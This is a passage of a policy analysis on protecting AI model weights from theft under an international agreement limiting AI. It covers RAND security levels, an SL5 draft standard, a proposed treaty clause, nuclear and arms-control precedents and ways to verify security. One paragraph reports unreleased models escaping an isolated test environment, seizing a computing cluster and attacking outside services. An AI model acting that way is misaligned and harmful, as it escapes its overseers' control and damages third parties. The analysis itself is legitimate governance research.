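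Officials may also not separate these reasons as carefully as the four-step claim does. "We might lose our lead" can refer to a rival's research, smuggled chips, distillation or stolen weights, and a president who wants to win the race doesn't need to say which worries him most. But anyone designing an agreement needs to distinguish them, because each problem needs its own solution.

What a government asks for in negotiations would be better evidence of its reasons. A government that refused limits mainly because it feared theft should become more willing to accept them as security improved, and it might offer to join an agreement if the other members protected their models too. None of the statements by American or Chinese officials described here contains such an offer.

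## What a shared duty to secure AI models would require

If poor security makes restraint too risky, a limits agreement could include a **shared security duty**, a term that requires every member to protect its frontier models to a set standard.

Every member has to take part because a thief will choose the easiest target. Suppose three members have models that are about equally good, and the yearly chance of theft is 2 percent for two of them and 20 percent for the third. If the risks are independent, an outsider has about a 23 percent chance of getting at least one model in a given year. Perfect security at the two careful members would only cut that to 20 percent, whereas bringing the careless one up to their standard would cut it to about 6 percent.

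### RAND's five levels

For its 2024 study on protecting model weights, RAND interviewed about 30 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies and defined five security levels. Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one below it and includes all of that level's measures.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, a cloud provider's data centers |
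| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
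| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, armed break-ins and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device. A thief who finds a poorly protected spare copy can ignore the defenses around the main one.

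The top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they run only a handful of top-priority ones. If an agreement had frozen progress, stealing a frontier model would probably be a top priority, because a copy would stay valuable for years. Protecting models from China or a similarly capable state therefore requires SL5. SL4 might be enough if the strongest spying powers were all members and kept their word.

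Even at SL4, the chance of theft would still grow with repeated attempts. Suppose SL4 stops 99 percent of standard operations, and a site faces ten of them a year. The chance of at least one theft is about 10 percent in the first year and 40 percent over five years. In the earlier example, a leading state was better off joining only if the chance of theft was below about 22 percent. On these assumed numbers, SL4 would keep the chance below that threshold for about two and a half years.

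Nobody knows how well the top levels would work. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, a security duty can make theft slower and more expensive but can't remove the fear of it.

### What SL5 looks like in practice

RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a treaty would need something more exact. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, data center operators and government specialists, published a first draft of such a standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

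The draft would keep weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas within a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would be in a single facility and run only approved code. Physical limits on bandwidth would keep the weights from leaving even if every other defense failed.

A bandwidth limit works because a model's weights are much larger than the text it produces. At 10 kilobytes per second, a two-terabyte model would take more than six years to send out. The same connection could carry about 2,500 tokens of text per second, enough for a few dozen people to use the model at once. But a commercial service producing a million tokens per second would need about 4 megabytes per second, at which a thief could send out the weights in six days. Compressing the file would shorten both times.

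The limit would therefore protect a model used only for internal research much better than one sold to millions of customers. Some of RAND's experts considered the measure extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

The draft also sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for those with more access. Two people would have to approve any critical operation on the protected models. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents, and suggest that governments may have to help.

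Chips are another obstacle. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and the protections sold with commercial AI chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. Better hardware takes years to develop. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

### Where the companies stand

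No leading AI company appears to have published a RAND security level that outsiders have confirmed. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that the companies' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. A company that allowed this would fail even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

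The companies' own statements are more reassuring, but the security they describe falls short of SL5. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not state programs that specifically targeted the company, which is close to SL3. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in its 2025 safety framework to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. It also noted that some precautions are worth much less if other developers don't take them, which is the basic argument for a shared duty.

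*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026 and based on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government, concludes that the AI field has yet to adopt systematic security practices and that no company can handle threats from states on its own. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and could profit from the paper's recommendations, though independent reviewers checked them for bias.

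An incident in July 2026 gives more direct evidence. According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters before attacking outside services. SL3 and higher levels assume that an attacker may already be inside the company's systems, and OpenAI's internal barriers failed against models that started there. The incident doesn't show that a foreign hacker could have broken in.

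Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, so the companies know what they lack to meet it. The task force's target date suggests that SL5 is at least a year or two away for any developer. There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has reached even SL4.

### What existing proposals ask for

MIRI's draft treaty includes a security duty but relies mainly on controlling AI chips. Under Article VII, the treaty's technical body would coordinate "fit-for-purpose security standards at monitored facilities", according to MIRI's *Summary*, which doesn't specify a security level. A backup copy of a model's weights can be stored without AI chips, so a standard that applied only where members keep those chips might not cover it.

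If an outsider tries to build superintelligence despite the draft's chip controls, Article XII allows members to impose sanctions and, as a last resort, to carry out cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. An outsider that stole a model only to use it might not trigger this article, because it would not be developing superintelligence.

The focus on training makes sense if the agreement comes early enough. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. If such a model already existed, they write, the agreement would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would take more invasive measures. Protecting weights would then matter much more, because a thief could do great harm without further training.

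*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats information security as part of nonproliferation, which aims mainly to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. For rival great powers it relies on deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. States can carry out that threat only if they can see what their rivals are doing, so universal SL5 protection might weaken the deterrence.

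The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025 comes closer to a shared security duty. It would require audits of developers' information security, models and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for developers of advanced models to meet strong standards for protecting model weights, test their defenses regularly and work with the government against major attackers. He wants a coalition of democracies to coordinate such rules, share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The coalition is meant to keep democracies ahead and to attract other countries over time, so China would probably start outside it. Amodei is not proposing an agreement to limit AI.

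American proposals often present security as a way to stay ahead of China. IFP wants defense and intelligence agencies to help write its proposed guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility, and it lists this among its measures to extend the American lead. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and facilities, also to protect American assets. Either plan could produce a standard that other countries could use, but neither makes security a condition of mutual restraint.

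### The nuclear precedent

Governments have already accepted a shared duty to protect nuclear material from theft. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in March 1980, after about two years of negotiations. It covered material for peaceful uses, mainly during international transport.

The convention sorts nuclear material into three categories by type and quantity, and two kilograms of plutonium falls into the top one. When states store top-category material during an international shipment, they must limit access to people they have checked for trustworthiness, and the guards must be in close contact with a response force. A member may not export material without assurances that it will have this protection in transit. Members must also make theft a crime, warn any other states a theft may concern, and help recover stolen material if asked.

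States were slow to accept duties to protect nuclear material within their own borders. The convention came into force in 1987 but left them largely free to decide how to protect material that never crossed a border. In July 2005, members agreed on an amendment that covered domestic storage, use and transport, as well as sabotage of nuclear facilities. It needed ratification by two-thirds of the members and came into force only in May 2016. The United States ratified it in 2015.

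The amendment gives states considerable freedom. It sets out 12 principles, including defense in depth and stronger protection for more dangerous material, which members must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Each state is responsible for securing its own nuclear material and enforces its own rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can send experts to review a country's security, but only if that country invites them. The agency's better-known inspections check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons and don't test physical security.

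This arrangement suits nuclear material better than AI models. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, and the police can sometimes recover it. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. A small theft of plutonium may not be enough for a bomb, but one copy of the weights is all a thief needs. Help with recovery, a central part of the nuclear convention, would therefore be worth much less for AI, and preventing the first theft would be worth more.

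The convention was also written with criminals and terrorists in mind. Making theft a crime may deter an employee from selling plutonium, but it won't deter a foreign intelligence service. The convention also excludes military material. An AI agreement with the same exception would leave out any model that a government had moved to its armed forces, and that might be the model a rival most wanted.

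The slow start is easier to avoid. Only a few countries have frontier models, so a security duty could come into force as soon as those countries ratified it. The nuclear amendment had to wait for dozens of countries, many of which had little nuclear material to protect.

### A model clause

A clause for a limits agreement could combine these ideas. The numbers below are starting points for negotiation.

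1. Each member lists every model it holds that is more capable than the best openly published one.
2. Members protect listed models to SL4 when the limits take effect, and to SL5 within three years.
3. Members keep each listed model at no more than five registered sites and delete all other copies.
4. Only vetted staff may handle the weights, and nobody may do so alone.
5. A member that has reason to think someone has taken its weights tells the other members within five days.
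6. No member may steal another's weights, or buy, run or host a stolen copy.
7. Members with strong security help the others meet the standard.
8. The limits take effect on a fixed date. A member that misses a security deadline takes its listed models out of use until it complies.

**Which models to cover.** The first term would cover only models better than any that people can freely download, because protecting the others would be pointless. Whenever a developer published a stronger model, the models it surpassed would come off the list. Under a halt, the list could only get shorter, and members could name each model instead of arguing about a definition. An agreement that only slowed progress would have to keep adding models.

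The clause covers weights but not the research behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting research methods, because they are spread across documents, messages and people's memories. A treaty could also cover research, but a fixed number of registered sites would make little sense for knowledge that employees remember.

**Copies and staff.** Five sites would be plenty for a research model but very few for a popular commercial one. Developers with customers around the world want to run their models in many data centers, so this term would cost the largest companies money. Members could allow more sites for released models and fewer for unreleased ones, which are often more valuable to a thief.

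RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company restricts access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. The number would matter less if software let researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

A halt would make both terms easier to meet. Developers would no longer need to move weights around large training clusters, and fewer researchers would need direct access. The models would also stop changing, so developers would have a fixed set of files to secure.

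**Reporting.** *AI Security Priorities* ranks better sharing of information about threats and incidents as the second most important task in AI security, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. But a company can report only what it notices. RAND warns that most of the advanced hacking campaigns it considers go on for years before anyone discovers them, so the five-day reporting period would often start long after the theft.

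A member might also hide a theft if it expected the others to abandon the agreement when they learned of it. The clause should therefore make a report trigger a joint response, such as cutting off the thief's access to chips, and penalize only members that conceal a theft. Detecting concealed thefts is a verification problem.

**Stolen copies.** The ban on hosting stolen models would connect the security duty to chip controls. A thief with few chips might try to rent computing power abroad, but the ban would require cloud companies in member states to refuse to run any model they knew was stolen. The companies might not recognize a stolen model, especially if the thief had retrained it or hidden what it was running.

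**Help for weaker members.** Strong members should pay for some of this because, in the example of the three members, bringing the weakest up to standard protected everyone far more than making the strongest perfect. Help could include secure hardware, facility designs and training for security staff. It could also include space in another member's secure data center, though a state that is behind might not want to store its best model in a rival's country.

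If members waited for SL5 before limiting AI, their models would be better protected but much more dangerous. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it will gain about 28 points by the end of 2028, more than three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Limiting AI immediately would avoid this but might freeze the leading state's models while they were still easy to steal.

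SL4 is a compromise between the two, and even reaching it might take a year or more. Without a fixed date, a member that wanted to keep racing could delay the limits by neglecting its own security. Taking insecure models out of use would give that member a reason to secure its models quickly.

### Domestic rules that could serve as a base

In the United States, the newest candidate is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed in September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

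In December the companies agreed that each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

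None of these dated commitments mentions the theft of weights, and "internal standards" suggests that each company may write its own. But the accord would create roles for checking safety controls, and the government could ask the people in those roles to check security as well. If all six companies adopted the same RAND level in January, the United States would have the beginnings of a national standard to offer other countries. The pledges would still be voluntary, so the government could not yet promise other countries that the companies would keep them.

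The US government used stronger powers in June 2026, when it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls. It then worked with the company to strengthen security before making them available (Fortune, 2026). This resembles the last term of the model clause, although the security measures may have been aimed at misuse rather than theft.

The US government also has a voluntary system for reviewing new models, but a treaty that copied it would leave gaps. An August article in Fortune (2026) reported that the system covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release, so a model that a company never plans to release could go unreviewed, even if it were the most valuable one to steal.

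California and the European Union have binding rules on securing AI models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. It also requires them to report certain incidents, usually within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft.

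The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Under the voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply, developers report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. The model clause takes its deadline from this code.

China already has its own security rules to build on. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow a five-level protection scheme, and systems at the third level and above generally need regular assessments. The Chinese levels are based on how much harm an attack on a system would cause, while RAND's are based on which attackers the system's defenses can stop. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on which Chinese requirements, if any, amount to SL4 or SL5. The SL5 draft is of limited help because it builds on American government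 standards, including the National Security Agency's rules for encryption equipment, and Beijing is unlikely to trust those standards to protect its best models.

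## Whether members could trust each other's security

A state that protects its own weights perfectly can still lose its lead if an outsider steals equally good models from another member. Before joining an agreement on AI limits, each government would want better evidence than the others' word that they protect their models well.

### How the risks add up

Suppose, for illustration, that five members each hold a copy of equal value, and that each has a 5 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that no copy is stolen in a year is 0.95^5, or about 77.4 percent. The chance of at least one theft is then about 22.6 percent in one year and 53.7 percent over three.

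Now suppose four members cut their annual risk to 1 percent but the fifth has a 30 percent risk. The chance of at least one theft in a year rises to 32.8 percent, almost all of it from the fifth member.

Members could also keep fewer copies. The next table assumes that each site holding a copy has a 1 percent chance of theft per year.

| Where the copies are | At least one theft in a year | In three years |
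|---|---|---|
| Five members with five sites each | 22.2% | 52.9% |
| Five members with two sites each | 9.6% | 26.0% |
| Five members with one site each | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| One site shared by all members | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Closing sites helps less if thieves then concentrate on the ones that remain, but members could also spend more on guarding each of those.

The risks may not be independent. A thief with the resources for only one attempt would choose the weakest member, so the yearly risk would be 5 percent in the first example and 30 percent in the second. Members might also share a flaw, for example in software they all use. Suppose five careful members each have a 1 percent risk in most years, but in one year out of ten somebody finds a shared flaw that raises each member's risk to 50 percent. The chance of at least one theft in an average year is then about 14 percent instead of 4.9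 percent.

Doubt about the other members' security can keep a state out even if every member is careful. Suppose each of the five members has a 1 percent annual risk of theft, but one government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that any given partner's risk is 30 percent. That government would estimate the chance of a theft somewhere at about 25 percent a year. In the earlier comparison of racing and joining, the leading state would join only if that chance was below about 22 percent. If inspections cut the government's doubt about each partner to one in twenty, its estimate would fall to about 10 percent, even though no member's defenses had changed.

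### Why security is hard to inspect

To break a cap on training, a state has to run thousands of chips for weeks, which gives inspectors something to look for, but it may break a security duty just by leaving a hole in its defenses, and a thief may find that hole before inspectors do.

According to *AI Security Priorities*, companies and regulators have no practical way to confirm that a developer meets RAND's security levels or similar standards. The agenda calls for research into whether different assessors reach the same verdict on a company, and whether companies that score well have fewer security incidents. Without such evidence, developers may get better at passing audits without becoming more secure.

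An inspector who can judge a member's defenses also learns how to get past them. To confirm that nobody can steal the model weights, the inspector needs to know where the copies are, who can reach them and what the alarms miss, which is the same information a spy would want. If the inspector reports a weakness to all the members, each of them learns how to steal from the member that has it.

A clean record is weak evidence of good security, because a thief can copy weights without leaving a trace. Suppose again that a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a partner's yearly risk of theft is 30 percent, and otherwise puts the risk at 1 percent. After three years without a reported theft, that 20 percent should fall to about 13 percent if victims notice half of all thefts, but only to about 19 percent if they notice one in ten.

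Members have one reason to trust each other's security, which is that a state that neglects it mainly exposes its own models. A state that secretly builds weapons, by contrast, hopes to gain from it. Most governments would want to protect their best models even without a treaty, but they might not spend enough, because some of the harm from a theft falls on other members. A member could also let a friendly outsider take a copy and call it a theft, and an inspector might be unable to tell the difference.

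### The same problem in arms control

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons because letting a rival see enough to be sure they aren't cheating may also help the rival win a war or an arms race. Fear of cheating can't by itself explain why agreements are so rare, they argue, because a state could remove that fear by being open.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other watches for it. A deal deters secret arming if:

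[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a failed attempt. A successful attempt becomes known at once. S is the total value the deal saves the two states, G is what the cheater gains from its new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. This version omits the model's discount on future payoffs.

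Assuming λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 60 and k = 1, the deal works if τ is at least 17 percent. If the weapons were twice as valuable to the cheater, τ would have to be at least 50 percent.

Monitoring can also reveal so much that the watching state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. States can agree on inspections only if the openness needed to deter cheating is less than the most that the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman find that if openness carried no such danger, a deal would always be possible and the monitoring would never need to be perfect.

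They test the argument on three cases:

- **Iraq after the Gulf War:** Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and inspecting them would have revealed how his guards protected him. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup.
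- **The great powers between the world wars:** They limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted these partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.
- **The Cold War:** The United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then decided that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987 after devising inspections that exposed less.

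The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of it. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a deal because each side refuses the monitoring that would satisfy the other's hawks. Their most persuasive example is the INF Treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union reached a deal after the inspections changed.

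The Soviet response to President Eisenhower's Open Skies plan shows the same fear. On July 21, 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange military information and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955) records the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev called the plan little more than a way to gather intelligence and said the right way to ease tension was to reduce armaments. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that he would have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime, and Eisenhower replied that in peacetime such knowledge would reassure both sides against a surprise attack.

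Historians at the US State Department note that the Soviet Union already had a policy of rejecting all international inspections, so a better-designed plan might have failed too. The Soviet Union also had a weakness to hide, since its missile force was much smaller than Americans later feared. A state with poor AI security would have a similar reason to keep inspectors away.

A duty to secure AI models probably makes the trade-off worse than in most of these cases. While an inspector counting missiles might see other secrets by accident, one checking AI security has to study the defenses that keep spies out.

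### Ways to check without revealing too much

The table compares five ways members might check each other's security.

| Method | What a good result would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by a trusted third party | A skilled team tried to steal the weights and failed | Available for weaker attackers, not for the strongest states |
| A shared standard with national testers | Each government vouches for its own developers | Could start soon |
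| Cryptographic proofs | A particular claim about data or computing is true | Early research for AI |
| Hardware guarantees | A chip can run the weights without releasing them | Several years away |
| Joint facilities | Members' own staff can watch the machines and guards | Shared guarding is possible now; jointly trusted computers are not ready |

With a member's permission, a neutral agency could try to break into its systems and tell the other members only whether it succeeded. Coe and Vaynman think that a third party like this could in principle avoid the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust it to report its findings truthfully and keep spies out. A state might not trust it to do so, because spies infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

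Good enough testers would also be hard to find. *AI Security Priorities* says that no commercial service can fully imitate an attack by the most capable states. To make up for the shortage of talent, it suggests giving testers a head start, such as an employee's login, access to the building and full knowledge of the system. It also favors tests led by governments, which know more about real attackers. But the governments best able to imitate a top state's hackers employ such hackers themselves, and other members would be reluctant to let them in.

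Test attacks can expose bad security more easily than they can prove that security is good. To be 95 percent confident that an attack has less than a 5 percent chance of success, members would need to see 59 independent attempts fail. To be equally confident that the chance is below 1 percent, they would need to see 299 fail. A serious attempt can take a skilled team months, so no agency could run that many. Permanent inspectors could at least check routine precautions. *AI Security Priorities* cites the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site.

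National testing would expose fewer secrets, because each government would inspect only its own companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would certify national regulators. Countries without a certified regulator could not import advanced chips, which would give them a strong reason to take part. The European Union already has some of the necessary rules. Its code of practice expects developers of the most capable models to use independent testing and simulated attacks (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

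The other members would still have to trust the national testers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying largely on members' own reports without formal inspections. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under the convention until defectors exposed the program. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it feared exposing proprietary information.

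A **zero-knowledge proof** is a cryptographic method that can prove some claims without revealing anything else, including the evidence. Nuclear researchers have built physical versions for checking that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports the first full demonstration of a measuring system with no software or digital logic, so inspectors don't have to search it for hidden code.

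With a simpler tool, called a **commitment**, a state hands over a scrambled version of a declaration. If it later reveals the original, others can check that the declaration hasn't changed. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) cites proposals to use commitments to make treaty declarations public in stages. A member of an AI agreement could commit to a list of every site holding its weights and reveal a few random entries for inspection. But no proof about the list can show that there are no unlisted copies or that no guard has taken a bribe.

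*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit where a data center connects to the outside world and record the traffic for later checking. It is meant to verify AI agreements in general, but it might also show whether a member was keeping to a bandwidth limit, or whether weights had left over the network. The design is still only an outline, and the device wouldn't detect an employee carrying weights out on a drive.

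Hardware could protect weights even from the people who operate the machines. The most ambitious idea in *AI Security Priorities* is a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store and run a model but have no command for releasing the weights. According to the agenda, building one would take several years, and someone could still copy much of the model's ability through distillation.

Members would also have to trust whoever built the hardware. Aarne and Petrie note that observers have long speculated that the National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest a design in which rival blocs would not have to trust each other's parts. Each bloc could build a security processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both processors and shut down if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also make one of two nested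 protective cases.

Inspectors would test a random sample of the finished devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspectors who examine one device in a thousand have a 63 percent chance of catching someone who has sabotaged a thousand devices. This helps against secret training, which takes many chips. But a thief may need only one sabotaged device to extract a model, and by the same formula inspectors would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

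*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for verifying treaties are the least developed. One of them, a meter built into each chip to count its computing, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari argues that hardware for treaties only has to reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, not prevent it. This makes sense for a cap on training, because members can respond before a violator finishes a long training run. It is less suitable for protecting weights, because the thief may already have a copy by the time members discover a broken seal.

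A joint facility would reduce the number of targets and let each member's staff watch the guards, the doors and one another. Belfield's paper describes a project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together at heavily secured sites, and might later reach agreements with adversaries. Sharing a facility would be harder for rivals, because every member's staff would be close to the other members' weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" and warns that the secure areas in existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

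That 2024 study is fairly optimistic about verifying limits on training, because physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Physical access is poorly suited to verifying a security duty, since it could also help someone steal a model. The study also recommends interviews and whistleblower programs, which could reveal careless practices without showing foreign inspectors the defenses.

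For the next few years, members could realistically combine national testing, resident inspectors to check routine precautions, and protected channels for whistleblowers, while keeping as few copies of their models as possible. These measures would probably expose a badly negligent member, but they couldn't show that a careful member was safe from theft by the strongest states.

### How AI changes attack and defense

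A security rating describes how well defenses work against known attacks, and AI is now quickly finding new ones. On December 2, 2026, US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to **post-quantum cryptography**, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

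Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found long-standing mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the official American post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to switch to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. They are keeping their methods secret and have tightened security around their most capable models.

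Newer encryption isn't automatically safe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to greatly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that researchers expect attacks to improve, and concludes that the best measure of an organization's readiness is how easily it can replace an algorithm.

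These findings show that a single discovery can weaken many members' defenses at once. A common security standard makes this more likely if it requires everyone to use the same products. A thief who took an encrypted backup of a model years ago could also read it if somebody broke the cipher. Under an agreement that had stopped progress, that model might still be among the best in the world.

Many proposed verification tools also depend on cryptography. A chip that reports its location or activity signs the report with a secret key, and a rival that could forge the signature could send false reports. Ansari describes one design in which security circuits on the chip check licenses with a signature method called ECDSA, using keys fixed at the factory. The post-quantum standards are meant to replace ECDSA, so treaty members that relied on such chips might have to replace the chips. Negotiators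 would do better to require hardware that members can update, although every update would give someone a chance to insert a flaw.

Members might also suspect one another of hiding the security flaws they discover. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their discoveries first and consulted it on what to disclose. If an American company found a flaw in the defenses China used for its models, telling China would protect the agreement, but keeping quiet would help American spies. China would face the same choice. A member that knew its partners had better AI might assume they could already break into its systems.

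AI also helps defenders. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), signatories of an August letter predicted more frequent and complicated attacks in the coming months, but also saw a "defenders' window" in which AI could help fix weaknesses that had built up for years. Developers can sometimes limit their strongest tools to defenders for a while. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

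A halt in AI progress could favor defenders. Members could use their existing models to search their own systems for flaws until the models found no more. That advantage would last only until an outsider built a better model, so members would have to repeat their security tests as outsiders' models improved.

Automation could also weaken rules that require two people to approve any access to the weights. *AI Security Priorities* warns that two AI agents trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots, so having one agent approve the other's actions gives less protection than having one person approve another's.

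### When sealed labs are harder to watch

Strong security keeps out spies trying to steal models, but also those checking whether a rival is complying with an agreement. Some arms agreements have relied on such spying to verify compliance. The naval treaties between the world wars had no inspections because spies could see the shipyards, and satellites made the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons possible in the 1970s.

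Coe and Vaynman call these closed deals, because each side monitors the other without the other's help. In the numerical example above, a closed deal works if a state detects at least 17 percent of failed attempts to cheat. If tighter security cut the detection rate from 25 to 10 percent, the deal would fail, and the two states would have to accept inspections or do without an agreement. Some plans for AI also involve spying. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for attempts to get around hardware controls and report them to an international body.

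Tight security would also weaken the deterrence by sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on. A rival that could no longer see into a lab might assume the worst and attack early, or start racing.

The conflict is less severe for large training runs because a data center's buildings, power lines and heat are visible from outside, even to observers who can't get near the weights. *How to Catch a GPU* uses about 10,000 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent as the threshold for a detectable facility, but the figure comes from a single analysis, and the paper says it did not fully investigate deliberate concealment. Observers also can't tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone.

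Good security can make some monitoring easier. If a model's weights can't leave a data center, inspectors can check how a member is using the model by watching that data center instead of searching the whole country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as a promising way to monitor the use of AI, though inspectors would first need to be convinced that the weights can't leave.

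*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that INF Treaty inspectors used a detector that could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off, so they could check for banned missiles without studying the others. Members of an AI agreement could similarly open their chip inventories and power records to inspection while keeping their model weights secret.

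Research would remain hard to monitor. A small team can work on better training methods with few chips and little power, and outsiders have often learned of secret programs only because someone disclosed them. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, and an opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. Under the strictest security levels, fewer people have access and they are supervised more closely, so a thief is less likely to recruit one of them, but they are also less likely to report a violation.

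## Why states that are behind may reject strict security rules

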